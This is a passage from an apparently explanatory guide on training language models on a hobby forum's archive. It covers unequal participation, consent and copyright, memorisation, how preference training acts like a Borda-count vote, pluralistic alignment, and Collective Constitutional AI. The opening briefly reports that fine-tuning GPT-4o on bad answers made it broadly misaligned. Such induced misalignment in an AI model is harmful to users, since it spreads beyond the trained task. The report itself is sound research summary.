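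On multiple-choice questions close to the stories, the copies ranked in the expected order. In conversations, both copies trained on stories did at least as well as the copy trained without them, and clearly better on two tests. It mostly made little difference whether the stories were good or bad, though on one test the copy trained on bad stories did better. When the models used tools to complete tasks as agents, all three had about the same average score. OpenAI's later training was much heavier than any a forum would do, so changes from a forum's fine-tuning might last longer.

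### Format, amount and starting model

The amount of text doesn't predict the size of these effects. Training on six thousand bad answers made GPT-4o misaligned on many unrelated subjects, while training on 340 million tokens of stories about badly behaved AI systems didn't make OpenAI's model behave worse in conversation than a copy trained without them. The bad answers were written as the assistant's own words, whereas the stories described what other AI systems had done. This difference probably matters, but the experiments also differ in model, subject and later training. Within a single dataset, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that misalignment generally grew as a model fitted its bad examples more closely, and that changing the learning rate schedule didn't prevent it.

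Nor does the amount of later training predict how much of a change it will remove.

| Study | First training | Later training | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Insecure code | 200 harmless examples | No misalignment |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | Documents on animal welfare | 5,000 instruction examples | No lead over questions and answers |
| Xing and colleagues | Short, popular tweets | 50,000 instruction examples | 17-point loss in reasoning and in safety |
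| OpenAI | Stories about AI systems | Reasoning training | Small gap between good and bad stories on similar questions |

Instruction examples may remove misalignment quickly because they restore the helpful assistant behavior the model already had. They contain little step-by-step reasoning and few refusals, so they can't restore those as easily. By the same logic, the model would easily lose a forum's stance on mites, because nothing in general instruction data supports it.

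The starting model clearly matters, since the same survey training moved Qwen's verdicts more than three times as far as Falcon's. But no study here trained a base model and its chat version on the same community text and compared their behavior. Training on the forum could weaken a chat model's existing safety behavior, while a base model would need further safety training that could weaken what it learned from the forum. The beekeepers can limit that second loss by mixing examples of their members' answers into the safety training, and they should repeat the fifty questions, the imaginary orders and the safety tests afterward.

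## Who speaks in a community's archive

The beekeepers' archive records what members wrote, which isn't the same as what they think. Members who write more have more influence on training, so those who only read have none. How much this distorts the model depends on how unevenly members write and whether the most prolific writers hold different views from everyone else.

### How unequally members write and vote

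In most forums that researchers have measured, a small minority writes most of the text. *The 1% Rule in Four Digital Health Social Networks* (van Mierlo, 2014) covers 578,349 posts in forums for people dealing with drinking, depression, panic and smoking. Only 19 per cent of the 63,990 registered members had ever posted. The most active 1 per cent wrote between 59 and 75 per cent of each forum's posts.

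Participation was less lopsided in a group closer in size to the beekeepers' forum. *Using a Facebook Forum to Cope With Narcolepsy After Pandemrix Vaccination* describes 774 people, of whom 60 per cent had joined a discussion, but the ten members who started the most discussions wrote 42 per cent of the posts and 35 per cent of the comments. Other forums have a larger share of silent users, and in the two British forums covered by *Understanding the Engagement and Interaction of Superusers and Regular Users*, 60 to 70 per cent of registered users never posted. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Sarah (2024), a member of the team that runs it, counted 13,700 logged-in users in a year, of whom 4,400 commented.

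The imbalance seems to be worst where people care most. In *Disproportionate Voices*, Kim and Noh (2025) analysed 260 million comments on Naver News, South Korea's largest news site. The top 10 per cent of commenters wrote half of the comments, and the bottom 50 per cent wrote 15 per cent. Commenting was more unequal on politics than on science or culture, and more unequal on popular articles. It also became more unequal as a presidential election approached. If forums work the same way, the beekeepers' longest argument about mites may be the least representative part of their archive.

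Many people rarely vote, even though it takes only one click. In *Consumers and Curators*, Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017) logged everything that 309 volunteers did on Reddit for a year. About half of the volunteers voted in less than 1 per cent of their interactions. For 73 per cent of the posts they voted on, volunteers hadn't opened the content or the comments first. This figure excludes votes on comments, which people can usually read before voting.

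Some forums also give active members stronger votes. *Revisiting the karma system* gives an example from the Effective Altruism Forum, where its writer had published fewer than a dozen posts and could already cast a strong vote worth three to six times a beginner's. Scores can also hide how many people voted. Reddit publishes only the difference between upvotes and downvotes, so a comment with 10 up and 5 down has the same score as one with 100 up and 95 down. Lin and Wei estimated the hidden counts for their benchmark from each post's overall ratio of upvotes, but even exact counts would describe only the people who voted, not the whole membership.

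This matters mainly if active and quiet members disagree, and there is some evidence that they do. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* found that people more involved in effective altruism gave lower priority to global poverty and climate change, and higher priority to the long-term future, than less involved people did. Involvement isn't the same as posting, but more involved people probably post more. In the panic forum, according to earlier work that van Mierlo cites, people with more intense symptoms used the support group more, while silent members completed more of the treatment sessions. A model trained on that forum would therefore learn mostly from people with more intense symptoms.

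The most active writers can also differ from the rest in tone. Kim and Noh's classifier labelled 61 per cent of comments by the least active 40 per cent of commenters as civil, compared with 40 per cent of comments by the most active 1 per cent. The share labelled hateful was 6 per cent in the least active group and 15 per cent in the most active. A beekeeping forum is presumably gentler than Korean political news, but a model trained on it could still pick up the tone of a few very active members.

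### A majority that exists only in the text

Suppose someone proposes that the forum require every member to treat for mites. Ten of the 1,000 members write 60 per cent of the posts, and eight of those ten support the proposal. Among the other 990, 396 support it, or 40 per cent. If everyone's posts reflect their views, then

support weighted by text = 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 64%

support weighted by member = 0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.40 = 40.4%

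A model that matched the proportions in the text would favour the proposal in about 64 per cent of its replies. A newcomer would hear that the forum's members want compulsory treatment, though almost 60 per cent of them don't support it. Training on preference pairs could make the model favour the proposal even more often if the same ten people also cast most of the votes.

The 64 per cent is also fragile. If two of the eight busy supporters changed their minds and their posts changed with them, support in the text would fall to 52 per cent, while support among members would fall by only 0.2 points. Survey statisticians describe this fragility with an effective sample size:

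effective number of people = 1 / (sum of each person's squared share of the text)

Each of the ten has a 6 per cent share and each of the others about 0.04 per cent, which gives an effective number of 28. So the archive's 160,000 posts measure average opinion about as precisely as answers from 28 randomly chosen members would. The posts are also a biased sample, because their writers weren't chosen at random.

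The beekeepers might accept this imbalance for some purposes. The ten may have written so much because they know a lot, and a model could reasonably learn from them how to count mites. The imbalance matters when people use the model to represent the whole forum, because they could mistake the views of these ten for the majority's.

### Caps, weights and surveys

The simplest remedy is to limit how many posts from each author go into the training set. If each of the ten wrote 9,600 posts and everyone else wrote about 65 each, the limit has these effects.

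| Limit per author | Posts kept | Share written by the ten | Support in the text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 160,000 | 60% | 64% |
| 1,000 posts | 74,000 | 13.5% | 45.4% |
| 100 posts | 65,000 | 1.5% | 40.6% |

A limit of 100 nearly restores the members' real division, but it discards 59 per cent of the archive. The lost posts might include the forum's best explanations of how mites spread. The beekeepers could keep those explanations by applying the limit only to threads about contested questions. They should randomly select which of each author's posts to keep, because keeping the most popular ones would let voters decide.

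Weighting keeps every post but counts prolific authors' posts for less. To make all members equal, the beekeepers would divide the weight of each post by its author's total output. This gives a member with a single 100-token post the same influence as one with 9,600 posts. If training covers the 16 million forum tokens twice, each member's equal share is 32,000 tokens, so the single post would count as if the model had read it 320 times. The model would probably memorise it, and a hurried remark would represent all of its author's views. As a compromise, the beekeepers could make each author's total weight proportional to the square root of their number of posts, which brings support in the text to about 44 per cent.

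Neither method helps represent members who never post, so the forum has to ask them directly. Asking 100 randomly chosen members for an hour each would be enough, but those who agree to answer tend to be more engaged. Of the 609 people who gave valid responses to the Effective Altruism Forum's 2023 survey, 79 per cent described themselves as considerably or highly engaged, compared with 49 per cent in a broader survey of the movement.

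Analysts corrected for this by weighting the answers, which reduces precision. If 100 beekeepers reply and 75 of them are regular posters, but only half of the membership posts, each poster's answer counts as 0.67 and each silent member's as 2. The effective sample size then falls from 100 to 75. Sarah also points out that weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences. The silent members who fill in a survey may not resemble the ones who ignore it.

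A survey produces percentages rather than text to train on, so the beekeepers still have to get the result into the model. They could classify the posts about the proposal by stance, then multiply the weight of supporting posts by 0.63 and the weight of the others by 1.66, which would bring support down to 40.4 per cent. They would have to repeat this for every question they cared about. The model would also explain the quiet majority's position in the words of the few opponents who post, though the two groups' reasons may be quite different.

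### Old opinions, missing people and machines

Moderators shape an archive before anyone trains on it. In the four health forums, they reviewed every post and removed those that broke the rules or didn't address behaviour change. A model trained on the remaining posts would have had little criticism of the programmes to learn from. If the beekeepers' moderators once deleted attacks on chemical treatment, weighting the remaining posts can't restore them. Much of what moderators delete is abuse that nobody wants in the training data, so it makes sense to ask them which arguments they also removed.

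People also leave a community, but their posts stay in the archive. *What are we doing about the EA Forum* (2025) reports that use of that forum had fallen steadily since early 2023. If critics tend to leave, recent text will show more agreement than older text. The beekeepers have to decide whether former members still count as part of the community.

Those who stay may change their minds. A beekeeper could have written 200 posts against treatment in 2015, lost her hives in 2019 and treated ever since without mentioning it. Dropping old posts would remove her outdated opinion, but also the principles that nobody has bothered to restate. Another option, which keeps those principles, is to put the date in front of each post during training and give the model the current date when it answers. The model can then learn that opinion moved, if enough people wrote about it recently. Dates also help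 in interpreting votes. A commenter on *Getting a feel for changes of karma and controversy* recalls that the Effective Altruism Forum introduced stronger votes in late 2018 and never adjusted the earlier ones, so a single score threshold would be harsher on old posts.

The archive contains only what members were willing to write in front of one another. Ines might condemn chemicals on the forum and quietly use them after a bad winter, while another keeper treats every year and avoids the subject to keep the peace. An anonymous survey would get closer to their private views. But I don't think private views should always take priority. Members may want newcomers to learn the standard they publicly uphold, even if some of them fall short of it.

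Finally, some of the text has no human author. *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (2025) identifies Reddit accounts that posted on the order of 10 million comments a month, or nearly four a second. Accounts like these are easy to exclude, as are official bots such as Reddit's AutoModerator, which Lin and Wei filtered out. To find copied text, Kim and Noh counted how many single-character edits would turn one comment into another. They concluded that repetitive accounts were too rare to affect their results much.

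Members who draft their posts with a chatbot are much harder to find. Sarah's own report on the forum survey mixes human and machine writing. She had ChatGPT rewrite a selection of respondents' comments in a neutral style, and an automatic summary of her post appears below it. She and her team labelled both, but a program that copied the page and ignored the labels would include them as the community's writing. Training on a lot of such text would bring back the assistant's manner, which the beekeepers chose a base model to avoid, and perhaps its opinions. They could use only posts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but they would lose almost four years of discussion. I would keep the newer posts and ask members to mark the ones a machine wrote, accepting that some members won't.

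### Permission to train

Even a fair sample of members' writing shouldn't be used for training without their consent. When the organiser of the 2022 plan to train a model on effective altruists' writing asked for sources, one reader supplied a copy of the whole forum, including authors' names and votes. Another suggested adding discussions from Facebook, Slack and Discord. The organiser asked whether people there considered their comments public. The reader replied that they probably didn't, and admitted not having considered that the model might leak its training text.

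In most countries, members own the copyright in their own posts, unless a post is too short or ordinary to qualify. The forum's operator has only the licence in its terms of use. Terms from 2010 probably let the operator store and display posts without mentioning model training. Bigger platforms now claim broader rights. Reddit's user agreement leaves ownership with users but lets the company train models on their posts, while its terms for outside developers forbid training without the rights holders' permission. In June 2025, Reddit sued Anthropic, alleging that it had taken posts without permission, but the users who wrote the posts weren't parties to the case.

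Copyright law doesn't always require a licence for training. The European Union allows text and data mining of lawfully accessible works unless the rights holder has reserved that use. In the United States, two federal judges found in June 2025 that training on books was fair use on the facts of their cases, though for different reasons.

Data-protection law also applies, because a post traceable to a person is personal data even if it is public. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the beekeepers need a lawful basis for using such posts, either the members' consent or a legitimate interest that the members' own interests don't override. If the beekeepers rely on legitimate interest, members can object. Text that reveals health, religion or political opinions needs a stronger justification. A congregation may process data about its members' beliefs in the course of its legitimate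 activities, but it can't disclose them outside without consent, so it would have trouble publishing a model that repeated them. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes that would make it easier to rely on legitimate interest for AI, so a group starting now should check the current wording.

Legal permission may also fall short of what a community regards as consent. New Zealand's sign language board said of AI training on public recordings that "public visibility does not mean people have consented" (Te Ao Māori News, *Tāngata Turi raise alarms over AI risks to New Zealand Sign Language*, 2026). An avatar trained on Deaf teachers' signing could also take their income and teach the wrong signs. The beekeepers' regular writers could make a similar complaint if newcomers stopped asking them questions.

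### Te Hiku Media and collective control

Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand, shows how a community can keep control and still train models. MIT Technology Review's *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022) describes how the station built its own language tools to help revive te reo, the Māori language. The station belongs to five iwi, or tribes. According to the Institute of Directors' *Future-proofing te reo with data science*, each tribal group connected to the station appoints its own representatives to the board, which considered how to manage the data responsibly before the station digitised its recordings.

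The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* reports that the archive holds around 1,000 hours of speech from more than 30 years. Te Hiku trains only on material that people contributed with full consent, and the contributors keep ownership. Outsiders can use the tools under a *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, licence. Kukutai (2024) explains that users must sign a legally binding agreement before using Te Hiku's programming interface, and that its licence forbids surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data and building new collections of Māori text.

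These are mainly tools for recognising and pronouncing speech, so they don't show whether a model can carry a community's values, but they show an alternative to asking each author separately. One person interviewed by The Spinoff argues that individual ownership of data is a European idea, and that information about a family or tribe belongs to many people at once. Forum threads are a bit like this. If Ines withdraws her posts about a quarrel, the replies will still quote her and describe what she did. A board can settle such cases, but it can also overrule someone who objects. A hobby forum also has much less authority over its members than an iwi does.

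A newer specification sorts the data before any training starts. *New Māori data sovereignty framework aims to protect data in AI systems* (Te Ao Māori News, 2026) reports that Karaitiana Taiuru led the development of 80 mandatory requirements for developers. They divide Māori data into *noa*, which an AI system may use, *tapu*, which requires consultation with its guardians first, and *rāhui*, which must stay offline. The beekeepers could borrow this structure without the sacred categories. They might train freely on public advice threads, ask permission from the people who wrote members-only threads, and never use private messages.

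The specification also lets a group withdraw its data from a system that turns out to be biased. Stored files are easy to delete, but one member's posts are difficult to remove from a trained model because no particular weights hold them. The dependable way to remove them is to train the model again without them. The computing costs about $80, so the beekeepers could retrain every year and leave out anyone who had withdrawn, but this wouldn't change copies of the model that other people had already downloaded.

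### What a model can reveal

Language models sometimes repeat their training text word for word. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of such passages from GPT-2. Some contained people's names, phone numbers and email addresses, and some had appeared in only one training document. Repeated passes over a small archive make such copying more likely.

IrregularChat's eight-pass model, which got 92 per cent of its training tokens right and 64 per cent of new ones, gives a sense of the scale. If mistakes are independent, the chance of getting the next 20 tokens of a passage right is

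training text: 0.92²⁰ ≈ 19%

new text: 0.64²⁰ ≈ 0.013%

So someone who knew how a member's post began would have roughly a one in five chance of recovering the next sentence. Real mistakes cluster, so the chance is much lower for some passages and much higher for others.

A model that repeats a sentence from a public forum does little extra harm, since a search would find the same sentence. The danger comes from text with a narrower audience. A beekeeper may have told 40 people in a members-only thread about his depression after losing his bees, and a model trained on that thread could repeat what he said to any newcomer. It could also repeat posts that their authors have since deleted.

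Ines's personal model contains more sensitive material than a community model because it trains on her private messages, but only she can question it. If it runs on her own phone for her own use, European data-protection law mostly doesn't apply, because it exempts purely personal activities. Her friends haven't agreed to the use of their messages, but a model only she uses adds little risk for them, since she already has those messages. The personal model becomes the riskier of the two if someone steals it or she lets it answer strangers on her behalf. A stranger could then try to draw out years of private conversation, much of it other people's.

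The beekeepers can reduce the risk for the pooled model by removing names and contact details, deleting duplicate posts and stopping training before the model memorises the text. They should then give it the opening words of a few hundred sensitive posts and see whether it completes them. A stronger method, differential privacy, limits how much any one member's text can change the model's weights and adds random noise during training. The limit works much like a cap on prolific authors, but the noise makes the model less accurate, and the loss is greater for a group of 1,000 than it would be for a group of a million. It is simpler to leave out the thread about the keeper's depression than to protect it this way.

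## Deciding which values the model should carry

Suppose the beekeepers have cleaned their archive, obtained permission and given every member equal weight. The members still disagree about mites, and the model still has to respond when a newcomer asks about them. If the beekeepers leave the answer to the training, they are still choosing a rule for combining people's views, because every training method uses one, and different rules can produce different answers.

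### Training as a vote

Suppose 100 members rank three answers: treat every autumn, count the mites and treat only if there are too many, or never treat.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 45 | Treat | Count first | Never treat |
| 35 | Never treat | Count first | Treat |
| 20 | Count first | Never treat | Treat |

After next-token training on one post from each member, the model's replies would match the members' first choices, with 45 per cent recommending "treat", 35 per cent "never treat" and 20 per cent "count first". If the forum set the model to always give its most likely answer, every newcomer would get "treat", which 55 of the 100 members rank last.

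Training on pooled preference pairs favours a different answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that it ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule named after an eighteenth-century Frenchman. With three options, each ballot gives two points to its first choice and one to its second:

treat = 45 × 2 = 90

count first = 20 × 2 + 80 × 1 = 120

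never treat = 35 × 2 + 20 × 1 = 90

The proof starts from the Bradley–Terry model behind DPO, in which σ(r(y) − r(z)) is the predicted chance that people prefer answer y to answer z. When the training loss is as low as possible, each answer's predicted and actual win rates match on average:

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of p(y preferred to z)

The right side is the Borda count on a scale from 0 to 1. Counting first beats treating by 55 to 45 and never treating by 65 to 35, so its average is 0.60, while the other two answers each average 0.45. The left side rises with r(y), so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. The fitted scores are 0.41 for counting first and 0 for the other two. The model would therefore predict an even split between treating and never treating, although 55 of the 100 members prefer never treating.

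The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, a model that can give any answer any score, and no information about who made each judgement. A forum's votes meet none of these conditions exactly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what happens without some of them. If some answers appear in more pairs than others, an answer's ranking depends mainly on how often it beats the ones that appear most. If a model's scores depend on shared weights, as in any neural network, it can rank an answer below one that everybody likes less, though the result doesn't show that such cases are common.

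The result also depends on the starting model. With β = 0.1, as in the earlier DPO example, training multiplies the odds that the model advises counting first by about 58. If the starting model's answers matched the members' first choices, the share advising counting first would rise from 20 to 94 per cent. But if the starting model advised counting first in only one of every 200 replies and treating in 55 per cent of them, the same training would raise counting first to 22 per cent, and treating would still lead at 43 per cent. Halpern and colleagues make the general point that Borda count determines which answers gain most, not which one ends up most common.

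Another familiar rule, instant runoff, drops the answer with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes to those voters' next choice. Here it drops "counting first", whose 20 votes go to "never treating", which then wins by 55 to 45. Each of the three answers therefore wins under some reasonable rule, even though the members' preferences are the same each time.

### What no rule can do

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should use it to choose a rule openly instead of inheriting one from a loss function. They begin with economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem about rules for ranking three or more options. Arrow wanted a rule to turn any set of individual rankings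 into one consistent group ranking. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking should too, and the group's order of any two options should depend only on how individuals order those two. He proved that only a dictatorship, where one person's ranking always prevails, satisfies all of these conditions.

Most rules violate the last condition, and Borda count does so here. Treating and never treating tie at 90 points only because of where members ranked "counting first". If the forum withdrew that option, never treating would win by 55 to 45. The beekeepers therefore can't choose a rule separately from choosing which answers to compare.

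Majority preferences can also be circular. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters who prefer X to Y by 12 to 11, Y to Z by 13 to 10, and Z to X by 15 to 8. Whichever option wins, a majority would have preferred another. Borda count picks Z. A rule called a maximal lottery instead picks at random, using probabilities that no other mixture of options can beat on average. Here it would choose X 27 per cent of the time, Y 64 per cent and Z 9 per cent. Halpern and colleagues describe a training method, Nash learning from human feedback, that approaches such a lottery by having a model compete against versions of itself. The lottery wouldn't keep the beekeepers' minority views, though, because counting first beats both rivals and so would always be chosen.

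Comparisons also record which answer people prefer but not how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about grants for poor students, so training on their preferences stops the chatbot from mentioning them. The majority benefits slightly, but a few students lose information they need to pay for college. Weighting preferences by strength would protect those students, but it could also let the people with the most extreme preferences decide.

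If each person makes only one comparison, a forum whose members are indifferent can produce the same data as one split into two strongly opposed camps. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell them apart. The forum would have to record which judgements came from the same member, information that ordinary preference training does not use.

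The forum could ask members for ratings instead, but this would give them a reason to exaggerate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, two people rate an answer 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves a 3. If the third person gives it a 0 instead, the average drops from 5 to 4. The median stays at 6 either way, so using medians would remove the incentive to exaggerate. No reasonable voting rule removes the incentive to vote strategically in every case. Strategic voting can also backfire. If the 45 members who favour "treating all" ranked "counting first" last to hurt their strongest rival, Borda count would elect "never treating", their real last choice.

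### Which answers people get to compare

No rule can select an answer that members weren't offered. If the forum's model drafted only "treat" and "count first" for members to compare, the 35 who would never treat would choose "count first," and the data would show them as supporting moderate treatment.

Language models tend to express similar values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which the survey company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between four answers to everyday requests such as travel advice. Three of the answers reflected different positions on a scale of values, for example from religious and traditional to secular. People's choices varied widely within every country. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their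 answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and the range of those answers covered only 41 per cent of people's preferences.

Developers usually collect preferences by sampling several answers from a model at random. Only 15 per cent of four-answer sets sampled this way contained an answer that leaned traditional. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", the share rose to 60 per cent. Models fine-tuned on the more varied sets beat the originals at expressing a chosen value about 70 to 90 per cent of the time, compared with roughly half for models fine-tuned on ordinarily sampled answers. Sampling from 21 different models didn't solve the problem either. The exact win rates are uncertain because GPT-4o both labelled the training pairs and judged the results, but it judged both approaches.

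Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single question. The beekeepers could do the same by writing one answer for each known position on mites before asking members to choose.

Near-copies of an answer can also change which answer wins. If the 45 members who favour treating split almost evenly between two wordings of the same advice, neither wording would have more than 23 first choices, and "never treat" would become the most likely single answer with 35. Borda count is also sensitive to copies. If extra versions of "count first" entered the comparisons, treating would move ahead of never treating, because treating does better against counting first than never treating does. Halpern and colleagues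 describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but somebody has to define "close". Software would rate "treat in August" and "treat in October" as almost identical, even though the timing may determine whether a colony survives.

### Keeping the disagreement

The forum could avoid choosing a winner at all. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways for a model to represent people who disagree:

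- **Overton pluralism** means giving every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. The beekeepers' model would explain treating, counting first and never treating in one reply.
- **Steerable pluralism** means answering from whichever perspective the user requests. A newcomer could ask what a keeper who refuses chemicals would do.
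- **Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as the population does, so "treat" would appear in 45 per cent of replies.

The distributional form suits a researcher who wants to simulate a survey of the forum, but it serves newcomers poorly because each gets only one answer. It also repeats harmful opinions as often as members hold them. A steerable model helps people who already know which camp they belong to, but it can reduce a camp to a stereotype, and somebody has to decide which perspectives to exclude. A personal model like Ines's is the extreme case of steering, so *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as part of the steerable form.

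The Overton form fits the forum's public model best. Its weakness is false balance, since a reply that gives three positions equal space implies that they have equal support. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has. The beekeepers can do this from a survey: "Of 100 members we asked, 45 would treat every autumn, 35 would never treat and 20 would count first." They would still have to decide which answers are reasonable, because a remedy that three members recommend might deserve a mention or might kill bees.

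*Modular Pluralism* (2024) describes a system that can work in all three ways. Its developers trained six adapters for the small chat model Mistral 7B, one on each of Feng and colleagues' politically sorted collections of news and Reddit text. Each adapter produced a small community model. For each question, every community model writes a comment. A larger model can then summarise all the comments, choose the one that best fits a requested perspective, or calculate its answer probabilities separately for each comment and average them, weighted by each community's share of the population. The larger model needs no further training, so the system works even with some closed models.

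The table compares this system with the larger model alone, with the same model told to reflect diverse values, and with a version that consults only the most suitable community model. All the figures are for chat models.

| Test | Larger model | Alone | Told to be diverse | One community model | All community models |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Judging a situation by a given value, % correct | Llama 2 13B | 21.0 | 27.9 | 35.0 | 52.2 |
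| | ChatGPT | 60.0 | 65.9 | 45.5 | 73.0 |
| Giving a US group's most common survey answer, % correct | Llama 2 13B | 44.8 | 45.6 | 40.3 | 50.8 |
| | ChatGPT | 53.1 | 48.9 | 46.0 | 56.4 |
| Distance from countries' survey results (lower is better) | Llama 2 13B | 0.322 | 0.337 | 0.352 | 0.286 |
| | ChatGPT | 0.435 | 0.390 | 0.418 | 0.316 |

The full system did best in every row, although these models are now old and a current one might gain less. It was weaker at covering every view. Answers that summarised all six comments reflected only about 15 per cent of the relevant values on a prepared list with Llama 2, and 29 per cent with ChatGPT. On average, only about half of the community models' comments appeared anywhere in the larger model's final answer, and a third of the sentences contained something no community model had written. If the beekeepers trained a separate adapter for each camp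 and let a commercial chatbot combine their outputs, the chatbot would in effect edit the forum's opinions.

The design makes it easy to add a missing group. Adding a model trained on text about Asian or African cultures brought the system 5 to 7 per cent closer to survey results from countries in those regions, without disturbing the others. A forum could similarly add an adapter for a camp it had overlooked. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one small model to present several perspectives without a separate summariser.

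### Writing the values down first

The beekeepers could also decide what the model should say and then write training data to match. Solaiman and Dennison did this for GPT-3 in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021). They chose eight sensitive categories and wrote a position for the model on each, such as opposing unhealthy standards of beauty. Then they wrote 80 questions and hired a professional writer to answer each in 40 to 340 words. Seventy were on broad subjects such as history and technology, and ten targeted categories where the model had done badly.

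They fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on these 80 texts, and trained control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. Three people rated how well the models' answers to new questions matched the positions, without knowing which model had written each answer. The models trained on the 80 texts scored higher than both the originals and the controls, so good writing alone didn't explain the gain. The effect was greatest in the largest models, and the largest one stayed within about 1 per cent of its original accuracy on most tests of ability. Some biases remained in a different form. After training, the words the models most often associated with women, which included "tomboy", described personality instead of anatomy.

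A small committee can write eighty answers in a weekend, which is far easier than cleaning 160,000 posts, and it can see exactly what it is teaching the model. But Solaiman and Dennison selected the topics, positions and questions themselves, through what they call a US lens. They acknowledge that no single entity should determine how models behave everywhere, and that setting positions for a large group can marginalise minorities within it. If a forum copied their method, the model would reflect the committee's values rather than the forum's, unless the members approved the positions before anyone wrote the answers.

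### Letting members write the rules

In ordinary Constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution. A model revises its own answers to follow the principles, then judges which of two answers follows them better. Developers use the revised answers and the judgements as training data. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), members of the public supplied the principles. The project was a collaboration between Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit.

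"Collective Constitutional AI" recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. It screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and propose their own. Each had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that training couldn't fulfil, which left 275 statements.

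The researchers didn't simply keep whatever most people liked. Software sorted participants into opinion groups by how they had voted, and each statement received a score for group-aware consensus:

consensus = (share agreeing in group 1) × (share agreeing in group 2) × …

There were two groups. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off score at about 0.72.

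Suppose 600 of the beekeepers accept treatment and 400 refuse it. Perhaps 90 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second would support a rule that the model should recommend treatment. That is 58 per cent of all members, an ordinary majority, but the rule's consensus score is only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A rule that the model should always explain how to count mites could get 90 per cent support in both groups and pass with a score of 0.81.

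Under this method, a group that votes together can block a principle, which answers part of the objection in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) that the process amounts to majority rule. A minority too small or scattered for the software to detect doesn't have this protection. The result also depends on how many groups the software finds. Agreement of 90 per cent in every group gives a score of 0.81 with two groups but 0.59 with five, which would fail. The method keeps only what the groups share, so it would leave the mite question out of the beekeepers' constitution. The model would then answer that question from its earlier training, even though the members wanted a vote because of it.

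Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The public version showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did equally well on language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. It tended to reframe contentious topics positively where the other model refused. These differences suggest the constitution had some effect, but the researchers had no direct measure of whether the model followed it. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained this way follows any particular principle.

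CIP later adapted the process for small groups. Its *Community Models* describes a web tool that uses the same kind of voting and the same consensus score but doesn't train the model. When a user asks a question, the model checks it against the community's constitution, drafts an answer, compares the draft with the principles and revises it. A group can therefore change a rule without retraining the model.

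Three of the communities that tried it were Sri Lankan journalists who cover technology policy, Nigerian social media influencers, and the Second Life Project, a group for people returning to society after long prison sentences. Members of the last group knew that a therapist employed by a parole department may pass on what clients say. In their constitution, they told the model to recommend talking to a lawyer before contact with a parole officer. Outside experts would probably not have thought of this instruction.

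All three groups completed a constitution and deployed a model, but then used it little. CIP gives several reasons. People easily agreed that a model should "be fair" but struggled to say what it should do differently. Most people also use AI alone and can get what they want from a commercial chatbot by writing a better prompt. CIP concludes that collective rules matter more in systems that no single user controls, such as a school district's tutoring software. It has published its code and a working prototype, and advises other groups to start with specific questions that existing models answer badly.

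By that reasoning, Ines doesn't need a constitution for a model that drafts her own replies. The forum's model is a better candidate for one, because its replies represent everyone on the forum to people who weren't part of the discussion. The beekeepers could vote on principles for how the model handles disagreement, and use their survey to decide what it reports about mites.

### Who counts as a member

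All these methods need a list of people whose views count, and none of them can produce that list. Suppose the forum lets 40 newcomers vote, and all of them want simple instructions, so they rank "treating" first, "counting first" second and "never treating" last. Treating now has 85 first choices out of 140 and wins under Borda count, instant runoff and every other rule described here, although nobody else changed their ranking. The members can't settle whether newcomers may vote by holding a vote, because they would first have to decide whether newcomers could take part in it. Political philosophers call this the boundary problem.

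Conitzer and colleagues start with everyone a system will affect. For the forum, that would include members who only read, newcomers who will follow the advice, and neighbours whose hives catch mites from badly managed ones. It might also include the bees, since Conitzer and colleagues suggest that people could speak for those who can't state their preferences, such as animals and small children. This principle is fair to outsiders but hard to apply, and it could leave the beekeepers a minority in a vote on their own model. If the group is too large to ask, the researchers suggest taking a representative random sample, electing representatives, or letting people delegate their vote to someone they trust.

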